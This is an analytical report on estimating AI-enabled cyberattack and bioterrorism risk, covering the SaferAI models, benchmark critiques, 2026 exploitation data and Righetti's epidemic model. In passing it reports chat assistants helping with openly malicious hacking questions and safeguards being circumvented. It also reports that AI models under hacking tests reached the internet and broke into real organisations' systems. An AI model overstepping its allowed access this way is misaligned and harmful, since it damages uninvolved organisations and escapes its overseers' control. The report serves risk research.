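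Murray and colleagues found a more even pattern in their nine models of cyberattacks, where all four factors contributed similarly to uncertainty about the total. This result rests mostly on answers from language models they prompted to respond as cybersecurity experts, so it is weaker evidence than a survey of people would be. It still supports the premise that the other factors are at least as uncertain as capability, but it casts doubt on the idea that the probability of success is much better known. If all four factors in the example were equally uncertain and the total was still within a factor of 37, learning one of them exactly would reduce that to a factor of 23.

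### Whether analysts let capability dominate

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in the safety frameworks that developers use to make decisions. It advises analysts who model risk directly to start with a limited set of scenarios, because a model that covers every scenario is extremely difficult to build.

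Jackson and colleagues make the broader criticism that analysts who write scenarios and estimate numbers as separate projects tend to quantify whatever they have data on instead of whatever causes the harm.

A rule that a company must add safeguards above a certain score is not an estimate of harm, so it cannot be a distorted estimate. Written risk assessments also cover more than the rules do. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It argues separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, and that the company has considered enough threats. The premise is therefore well supported for decision rules but needs checking case by case for explicit estimates.

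### Level and change

The best defence of relying on capability begins with the difference between the level of risk and a change in it. In the extortion example, a doubled success rate doubled the risk as long as nothing else changed. Dividing the later risk by the earlier one shows why:

(actors × attempts × 2 × probability × harm) ÷ (actors × attempts × probability × harm) = 2

The other factors cancel when the analyst takes the ratio of the new risk to the old. If there are ten times as many criminals as she thinks, both of her totals are too low by the same factor, and the risk has still doubled. She can be confident of that even if she doesn't know whether the harm is $270,000 or $370 million a year.

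Some errors in the test cancel too. If it overstates the real success rate by a factor of five at both dates, the ratio is still right. The errors don't cancel if the quality of testing changes between the dates. GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt result rose fourteenfold when it was tested with better tools, although the model had not changed. The rise would be partly real if attackers had adopted those tools in the meantime, but not if they could have used them all along.

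Murray and colleagues take a similar view of their own results. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. They divide a rise in risk among its causes using the logarithm of each factor's increase. If the probability of success doubles and attempts rise by half, the risk triples, and the higher probability of success accounts for 63% of the increase. A factor that stays the same accounts for none of it, however uncertain its level. An analyst who says capability caused most of a rise in risk may therefore be right even if she knows very little about intent.

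Some decisions, however, depend on the starting amount as well as the change. A doubling from $370 million might justify several expensive safeguards, while a doubling from $270,000 would hardly justify one.

### When capability changes the other factors

The cancellation works only if the other factors stay fixed, and a more capable model may change them. Suppose that tests again show a doubled success rate against current defences. The analyst thinks that attempts have probably doubled as well, with a 90% range from no change to a fourfold increase. She also thinks that better defences have cut the success rate to 30% of what it would otherwise be, with a range from 10% to 90%. Her best guess for the change in risk is:

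2 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.2

If those two uncertainties are independent and lognormal, the change in risk is uncertain by a factor of about 3.7 either way. The risk could have fallen to a third of its old level or risen to more than four times that level. The chance that it rose is only about 59%, so she cannot be confident about the direction of the change even though the test was perfectly accurate. She still knows far more about the change than about the level, which was uncertain by a factor of 37.

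Righetti's model includes a scenario in which AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, and the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. He assumes that attempt rates double among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology, and notes that people who are more likely to succeed may also be more likely to try. With his rounded central values, the risk rises about eightfold, but it would rise less than fivefold if attempt rates stayed the same.

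Even if nobody's willingness changed, uncertainty about intent would not cancel out when comparing risk before and after the AI arrives in this model. Before the AI arrives, biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the expected attempts by people capable of success. With the AI and unchanged attempt rates, their share falls to about 30%, because many more people with less training become capable. The risk therefore depends mainly on the biologists' willingness before the AI arrives and on everyone else's afterward. An analyst who misjudges one group's willingness by a factor of ten but is right about the other's will get the change in risk wrong as well as its level.

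### The defence from cost

Even an analyst who accepts all this may have to work with capability results because she can get them in time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capability, but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds day to day. They think risk estimates should have a more direct role if they become more reliable.

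Murray and colleagues give a similar reason for using benchmarks. They would prefer controlled studies that compare attackers' success with and without AI, but such studies are expensive, and nobody could run a realistic one with state spies. These studies also cover only existing models, whereas experts can estimate what would happen if a future model passed a harder benchmark.

This defence depends on what the alternative would achieve for the same money. In the earlier example, a modest improvement in the estimate of the attempt rate was worth as much as a perfect capability test. Righetti expects uncertainty about the attempt rate to be harder for researchers to reduce than uncertainty about his other factors, although government agencies with private information may have more options. If he is right, a company without such information can reasonably spend most of its budget on capability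 tests. It would still have to revisit its thresholds when attackers or defenders change their behaviour, because the judgement about acceptable risk behind each threshold would be out of date.

### The opposite error

Analysts can also go wrong by giving a measured trend too little weight. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

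In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

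Todd attributes his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. An analyst who discounts recent test results because the faster pace may not last could make the same mistake.

Relying on an aggressive projection also has risks. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid, accelerating progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's own writers, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated earnings, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

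Todd scored forecasts mainly about capability, use and revenue, and none about harm. They are a good reason to take capability trends seriously when estimating what attackers will be able to do, but they contain no evidence about how many people will attack or how well defenders will respond. Forecasters also did better on one question further from the tests. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by this point. Anyone who assumed those effects would grow as fast as the test scores would have been badly wrong.

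## Benchmark scores and defender response in estimates of cyberattack risk

Cybersecurity is a good place to look for these biases because researchers have many tests of what AI models can do to a computer system, and companies keep records of some real attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that many papers present a completed hacking task as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur, and estimates the damage. A benchmark covers the first part and some of the second, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. It doesn't measure whether attackers would find the tool worth adopting or how much harm they would do with it.

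Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Several studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are measures a quality that those scammers deliberately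 avoid.

The phishing figures are suggestive at best. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may just be slow to adopt the tools, and a count of reported attacks does not show how much money each attack made.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also describe what looks like a streetlight effect in their own field. In 2013, researchers showed that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make an AI model misidentify it. More than 7,700 publications that cite this work deal with such attacks on image classifiers. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using such an attack to cause harm in a real system. People who wanted to fool a camera usually did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

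They propose that analysts ask four questions about adoption instead of relying on scores: whether the tool cuts attackers' costs, lets them handle many more victims at once, works for people with little expertise, and helps them get past defences. Analysts would then judge the damage by considering who is likely to adopt the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers.

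Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three chat assistants, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 100 questions they wrote. The questions were of the kind someone might ask during an attack, such as how to search part of a Linux system for passwords and keys. The models agreed to help with at least 90% of the questions and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, lower than those results alone might suggest, because the assistants sped up known techniques without making attacks much cheaper or enabling a novice to carry out a whole one.

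An analyst using Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework has to ask about attackers, but the framework doesn't provide the answers. They based the ratings in their case study on their own judgement and didn't estimate an attempt rate that could be checked against later events. Their verdict also applies to chat assistants from 2024, and they expected tools that automated more of an attack to be a greater concern.

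Some of their recommendations would produce better evidence about intent. They want researchers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have and to report what the model costs to run, because a large saving is a reason to expect more attempts. In one case they cite, an AI model debugged a software library for less than $2, while a skilled person needed more than two hours. They also want researchers to assess the risk before building a benchmark, so that the benchmark tests the capabilities most likely to matter.

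The objection to this last proposal is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will matter, so it is safer to test many and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that risk frameworks, including theirs, miss important things. They reply that researchers can't study everything, so they have to set priorities.

### How the SaferAI models work

Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, give numerical estimates for the questions that Lukošiūtė and Swanda answer in words. They first chose nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state agency stealing weapons designs. Others involve theft of data and passwords, attacks that flood a website with traffic, sabotage of power networks, and ransomware (software that locks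 a victim's files until the victim pays) used against small and large firms.

Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios, favouring attacks that had often happened before and including only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. An average across the nine would therefore tend to overstate how much AI adds to cybercrime as a whole. But the set leaves out attacks that only AI would make possible. Murray and colleagues say that their method cannot easily deal with these, because it multiplies the number of attackers before AI, which in these cases is zero.

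For each scenario, they then estimated the risk in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. For ransomware against small firms, the rough calculation is:

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The 6.4% is itself a product of probabilities, since the attackers have to succeed at every step. For example, Murray and colleagues estimate a 65% chance that the attackers spread from the first computer to the rest of the network, and an 80% chance that they lock the files at the end.

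They could check this baseline against the money criminals actually received. Their figures imply that the ten groups, with about ten members each, collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they assume are in the business earned as much per person, the total would be about $600 million. The research firm Chainalysis put global ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The comparison makes it unlikely that the estimate of attackers' activity is wrong by a factor of 100, unless another error offsets it. It doesn't confirm the separate factors, because half as many groups making twice as many attempts would earn the same total.

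In the third step, Murray and colleagues reviewed more than twenty benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real flaws that software companies had paid people for finding. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, using the fastest human team's time for Cybench and combined rankings from language models for BountyBench.

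Murray and colleagues then asked experts to estimate each factor in the risk model, supposing that an AI model could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After an online discussion, everyone answered again. The human experts did this only for ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

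Finally, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This produced a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with the AI models of October 2025 than with no AI, and much higher again with a hypothetical model able to solve the hardest tasks. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, estimated risk with the 2025 models was below the no-AI baseline. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was that they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. This lowered the average by cutting off the rare, very large values, a statistical effect unrelated to what attackers would do.

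### Estimating attackers from benchmark tasks

Murray and colleagues link the benchmarks to the number of attackers and their attempts as well as to the chance of success. These are some of the links in the small-firm ransomware model:

| Factor | Benchmark | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | BountyBench | Some tasks involve attacking public-facing software |
| Number of attackers | BountyBench | The tasks resemble the early steps of an attack, which should correlate with how many groups try |
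| Attempts per attacker | BountyBench | The early steps should also correlate with how many attempts a group can make |
| Spreading through the network | Cybench | Neither benchmark fits well, but a few Cybench tasks use several servers |
| Getting the victim to pay | Cybench | Neither fits well, but better encryption may strengthen the demand |
| Size of the ransom | Cybench | The link to either benchmark is probably weak |

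This affects how to read one of their main results, that no single factor was consistently responsible for most of the increase in risk and that attempts per attacker were never the largest cause. In these models, the number of attackers rises because the benchmark level rises. The even split among the factors therefore shows how the experts distributed the effect of a better AI model. It is not independent evidence about criminals, so it does not answer the critics, even though capability does not seem to dominate. If the police arrested half of the gangs, the benchmark results would not change, and somebody would have to revise the baseline by hand.

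The summary of the experts' discussion shows that they still considered behaviour when deciding how much each factor should rise. Some doubted that better AI would produce many new ransomware groups, because the hardest part is being accepted by an established gang. LockBit, one of the best-known gangs, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that people in countries with weak law enforcement could work alone using freely available old code, although victims may not take an unknown group's threats seriously.

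The experts also disagreed about how AI would affect the number of attempted attacks. AI could automate the slow technical work, but a gang that attacked much more often might attract the authorities' attention. According to the summary, this second consideration was hard to take into account, as one would expect if measured capability were easier to think about than the authorities' response.

The simulated experts were cautious in estimating the number of attackers. From a baseline of ten groups, their most likely figure was 12 with the AI of October 2025 and 18 with AI that could solve every BountyBench task. Between those two cases the BountyBench score rises eightfold, from 12.5% to 100%, but the number of groups rises by only about half. Their 90% range for the second case runs from 5 to 64 groups, so they did not treat a precise score as grounds for a precise estimate. They may still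 have raised the number by too much or too little.

The capability level used in the risk model is also less exact than the benchmark score. The best AI agent on BountyBench had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and those from 1 to 15 add up to 120, they treated the agent as able to solve the first 14 tasks. It had failed 12 of those and solved three much harder ones. They call the procedure imperfect, but some such approximation seems hard to avoid because the experts' answers assume that an AI model solves tasks in order.

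### Signs of bias in the experts' answers

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend weeks on the study, which would push the estimates up, but sceptics might equally have joined to make their case. With nine participants and no answers from the other 34, we can't tell whether either group skewed the estimates.

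Each participant had to make 50 estimates, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and give a range and a written reason for each. Some answers suggest that this was too much. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of one factor. Murray and colleagues list this as an oddity, but the expert might have carefully concluded that the factor doesn't depend on how good AI is at hacking, which would make this the least anchored answer in the study.

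The other human experts' estimates rose steadily as the tasks got harder, while the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell. Those falls are mistakes, because a more capable AI model should not help an attacker less. But Murray and colleagues suspect that the human experts were consistent partly because of the questionnaire, which showed them all five tasks together in ascending order of difficulty and so encouraged ascending estimates. An expert who saw only the middle task might have given a different number. The experts were therefore right to raise their estimates as the tasks got harder, but they may have raised them by the wrong amount.

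Estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. This could be because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or because the five tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty. In the second case, the estimated number of attackers would depend partly on which tasks the researchers happened to pick.

The clearest sign of a streetlight effect is in social engineering, the manipulation of people instead of machines. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for it, so they used the two hacking benchmarks and assumed that skill at hacking is some indication of skill at deception. Their experts questioned a similar assumption about negotiating ransoms. One argument was that developers now train models heavily on technical tasks, so a model can become a much better programmer without becoming a better writer.

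Of the nine scenarios, amateur phishing, which depends on social engineering, had the largest estimated increase in risk with the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts gave sensible reasons, such as personalised emails and quick research on victims, but a hacking score provides no evidence for either. They also expected a large increase in the number of phishing attacks, whereas Lukošiūtė and Swanda had found no such increase in the records for 2023 and 2024. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the records come from a time when models were weaker and cover all kinds of phishing, while the scenario covers diverted invoices. But the recorded counts of phishing attacks would still be better evidence for the number of attempts than either benchmark.

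Other results suggest that the experts did not give capability too much weight. As they considered harder tasks, they disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage, but not about the probabilities. People should answer this way if they know they can infer little about criminals from a high score. The upper limit on probabilities cannot explain why disagreement about attackers and damage grew.

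However, individual experts did not always know when to be unsure. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert, whose confidence hardly changed with distance from the average, to 0.8 for another.

In the comparison between human and simulated experts, who worked from the same benchmark tasks, uncertainty about quantities matters most. The two groups' estimates of probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and in places the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as large. Two 70% differences are enough to produce a gap of that size, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, or about one eleventh. The groups could therefore agree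 almost completely on how much AI would help an attack succeed and still disagree tenfold about the harm. Because the simulated experts gave lower estimates, Murray and colleagues think that the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

### What the models leave out

Murray and colleagues model in detail how attackers might use AI, but not how defenders would react. They explain that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and that others could add defenders to the model later. Slower adoption is a reason to model the defenders' response with a delay, but not to leave it out. If firms caught up after six months, an estimate of a year's harm that ignored their response would still be too high for the second half of the year. In the earlier example of extortion against small firms, harm was expected to double but fell slightly because defenders used the same AI.

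The risk models also assume that attackers can use an AI model's full capabilities, as if it had no safeguards. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that people can still get around the safeguards on even the most advanced AI models. The case study by Lukošiūtė and Swanda supports this assumption. The three assistants it tested agreed to help with 64% to 81% of the questions when these openly stated a malicious purpose, and with 90% to 99% when the wording was neutral. As safeguards improve, Murray and colleagues would account for them by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If only half of attackers did, the harm that AI adds would be roughly half as large.

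Both omissions make the estimates of harm higher than they would otherwise be. The anchoring that Murray and colleagues warn about could have the opposite effect. They asked an expert to correct a finished baseline model, and they worry that she stayed closer to their numbers than she would have if she had built the model herself. The experts who estimated the effect of AI also saw the baseline values. If those values anchored them, they would have kept their estimates too close to the level of risk before AI and underestimated what a capable model adds.

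Murray and colleagues use benchmarks despite these problems because they want to estimate future risk. Once experts have linked tasks to factors, anyone can enter the scores of a new or hypothetical AI model and get a new estimate without questioning the experts again, which records of past attacks don't allow. But the links go out of date as well as the scores. Murray and colleagues note that criminals keep changing their methods and that ransom payments fluctuate wildly from year to year. The gang Cl0p, for example, used to steal and lock its victims' files, and now increasingly just steals them. A user who enters every new score but keeps the old links and the old baseline would update only the part that is easy to measure.

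The published risk models use old scores. Their figures for "current" AI date from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and OpenAI's Codex agent, running the o3 model, solved 12.5% of BountyBench. Progress on Cybench was already fast, as GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% in May 2024. By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra. The 2025 results are therefore of little use for estimating today's risk, and the case in which AI solves the hardest tasks probably better reflects what attackers could now do with the best AI models.

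### Recorded and exploited flaws in 2026

Data from the past year allow a rough comparison between the security flaws AI can find and what attackers do with them. A newly discovered software flaw normally gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people who use AI to search for flaws. Yet the proportion of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

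If attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, the number they exploit doubles when the total doubles. At a share of 1.4%, they would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222. A constant share therefore does not show that AI has greatly improved the search for flaws while attackers have hardly reacted.

The share also changed over a longer period. It fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck data reported by Garrity (2026) in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, attackers began to exploit 495 flaws, only 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws rose by 45%.

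Exploitation may have accelerated sharply after June, despite the word "steady". If the 1.4% reported in November applies to the year's total so far, and not just to the first half, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws by then. About 900 of those would have come after June, nearly twice as many as in the first half of the year, in three quarters of the time.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also points to faster growth. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports its count of 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two thirds more per month. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites Google for an increase in exploitations of almost 100%. Google's totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's, apparently because Google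 counts only flaws both disclosed and exploited during the period, whereas VulnCheck includes older flaws that attackers have just started to use.

Delay makes the share even harder to interpret. Attackers often begin to exploit a flaw months or years after it enters the catalogue, so a surge in new flaws raises the total at once but the number of exploited flaws only later. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 2% of each year's new flaws, half of them in the year of publication and half in the next. With 48,000 new flaws every year, they would start exploiting 960 a year, or 2%. If the number of new flaws then jumped to 100,000, they would start exploiting 1,000 of the new ones and 480 from the year before. The share would drop to about 1.5%, although the attackers had not changed their behaviour.

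Garrity warns about this delay, but his best evidence is largely unaffected by it. He counted only the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. He found about 200 in the first half of 2026, practically the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though attackers had many more new flaws to choose from. Something other than the supply of flaws limited attackers in that period, perhaps the number of skilled people or profitable targets. An analyst who assumed that attacks would increase in line with discoveries would have been wrong.

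Attackers did start exploiting flaws sooner after publication. The median time was 80 days for flaws first exploited in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

None of these figures measures any of the four factors in the risk formula. A flaw that lets criminals into one company counts the same as a flaw that lets them into 50,000. The total is also a poor measure of danger because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, makes the same complaint about software updates that advertise a thousand fixes. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams look at evidence of exploitation as well as severity scores.

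The number of recorded flaws largely measures defenders' work. When researchers find a flaw with AI and report it, the software's maker has a chance to fix it. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, close to the rate for all flaws. He concludes that advanced models currently help defenders more than attackers and that the danger has been exaggerated. His figures fit that view, but they cannot include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

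A patch can also help attackers, because it shows which part of the program was faulty and anyone who has not yet installed it remains exposed. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study published patches and turn them into attacks. They attribute most of this year's increase in exploitation to the rapid use of such high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in previously unknown ones. Defender response can therefore raise an attack's probability of success for a while before lowering it. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make software harder to attack than ever in the long run, after a dangerous period. A risk model that holds defence constant would not capture that sequence.

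### The PHP flaws

A dramatic example of defender response this year involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were patched, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

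An estimate based only on AI's ability to find a way into software that runs most of the web would have been frightening. But five days later, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reported successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. There were no reports of mass attacks on real sites.

Defenders repaired or shielded their sites within days, which may explain the quiet week. Criminals may also have found the flaws hard to use on ordinary sites, or had easier ways to make money. The same outcome fits all three explanations, but they have different implications for the next such flaw. If the emergency response was the reason, an analyst who took the quiet week as proof that attackers were not interested would set her attempt rate too low. The response also took staff time and led to lost access, which an estimate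 of harm from successful attacks would leave out.

It is also possible that attacks took place and nobody had noticed them yet. How much the silence should reassure an analyst depends on how likely she would have been to hear of an attack by then. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are exploiting the flaws on a large scale. If such a campaign would come to light within five days 95% of the time, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 5%. If it would come to light only 30% of the time, she should lower it just to 41%:

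(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

The first case is closer to ransomware, because victims notice at once that they can't open their files. The second is closer to a spy or thief who installs a backdoor and waits. Garrity's median of 80 days between publication and the first evidence of exploitation suggests that five days is often too short, but so many people were watching PHP that they would probably have noticed attacks sooner than usual.

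Murray and colleagues face the same problem when they estimate the number of attempts. Criminals do not publish their failures, and companies often fail to detect attacks or keep quiet about them to protect their reputations. An analyst who relies on the records will therefore underestimate the number of attempts and overestimate the proportion that succeed.

### Attacks that used AI

In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first case it had found of an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), this one would have let the attacker get past two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password.

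The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the company's discovery of the flaw may have prevented this. Google also told the software's maker about the flaw. A record of successful attacks would omit this case, which provides evidence on three of the factors: the AI had the capability, at least one group had the intent, and a defender probably reduced the harm to little or nothing.

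Google inferred from the style of the attackers' code that they had used AI. The code had far more explanatory comments than a person would normally write, and it included a severity rating for the flaw that the AI had apparently made up. An attacker could remove these traces in minutes. Counts of AI-assisted attacks are therefore likely to be too low, and most likely to miss the most careful attackers.

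Some intrusions by AI agents have succeeded without a criminal's involvement. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that models being tested for hacking ability reached the internet and gained access to the systems of real organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had chosen these organisations as targets, so an analyst who started by counting criminals and their attempts would have put the risk of these intrusions at zero.

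## Attacker intent in estimates of AI-assisted bioterrorism

The cyber models required experts to estimate the number of attackers from a benchmark level. Righetti's bioterrorism model for the research organisation GovAI has a separate term for intent, and he looks for evidence about it in the history of violence. His figures therefore show how much a risk estimate changes with capability when willingness to attack is estimated separately.

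### A model with a separate attempt rate

Righetti considers one narrow scenario. A lone attacker, or a group of up to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and releases it, and more than 10,000 people die. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. The model leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, and he suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. Six parameters multiply together:

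expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Laboratory success is the share of people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. Operational success is the share of those people who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. The attempt rate, which Righetti calls the radicalisation rate, is the share who would spend at least a month of a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon.

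In his main AI scenario, a randomised trial has found that AI enables an extra ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of judges has rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The table gives his values before and after these findings. The last two rows are the products of the rows above them.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science or engineering degree | Everyone else with the means |
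|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| People able to succeed | 20,000 → 40,000 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Attempts by able people per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 2 → 44 | 0.7 → 13 |

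(Righetti's own table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his text uses the figures as success rates.)

He gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so with these rounded values the annual probability of an epidemic rises from about 0.17% to 1.4%. His published results, which come from a simulation that draws each parameter from a range, are slightly lower, at 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) before the change and 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) after it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

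In the simulation, the number of able people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because nearly all of the newly able people lack a doctorate in laboratory biology and Righetti assumes that such people are much less likely to try. An analyst who assumed that attacks would increase in proportion to the number of able people would have overestimated the increase in risk by more than half.

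Righetti also varied the laboratory success rate and the attempt rate of science and engineering graduates, separately and together. If only their success rate rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their attempt rate rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

### Where the attempt rate comes from

Nobody has yet caused an epidemic through terrorism, so Righetti could not calculate an attempt rate from past successful attacks. He compared four kinds of indirect evidence instead.

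| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Past attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | about 0.01 |
| Other violence, mainly plots to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 |
| Number of people with certain extreme beliefs, and how often extremists turn violent | more than 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, for science and engineering graduates | less than 0.01 to 100 |
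| Righetti's choice for science and engineering graduates | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) |

All of these estimates rely heavily on judgement. For the first row, a researcher read the histories of past plotters and judged which of them would have tried to start an epidemic if they could have. She found about two who had science or engineering degrees. For the third, Righetti estimated how many Americans hate humanity or long for the apocalypse, partly from the membership of online forums. He gave the survey less weight than the historical comparisons because some answers seemed unreasonably high.

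The second row appears to contain a mistake. In an appendix, Righetti counts 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, a period in which the US averaged about 175 million adults. That is roughly 14 billion person-years, or one plot per 400 million person-years. But the table in his main text lists 32 plots per 400 million person-years, a rate 32 times as high. With the right figure, this row would be about 0.0025, and both historical comparisons would be below the rate he chose.

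The same appendix ends with a much lower attempt rate for non-experts of one in a billion a year (range one in 5 billion to one in 50 million). The main model uses about one in 33 million for science and engineering graduates, which is 30 times as high and above that range.

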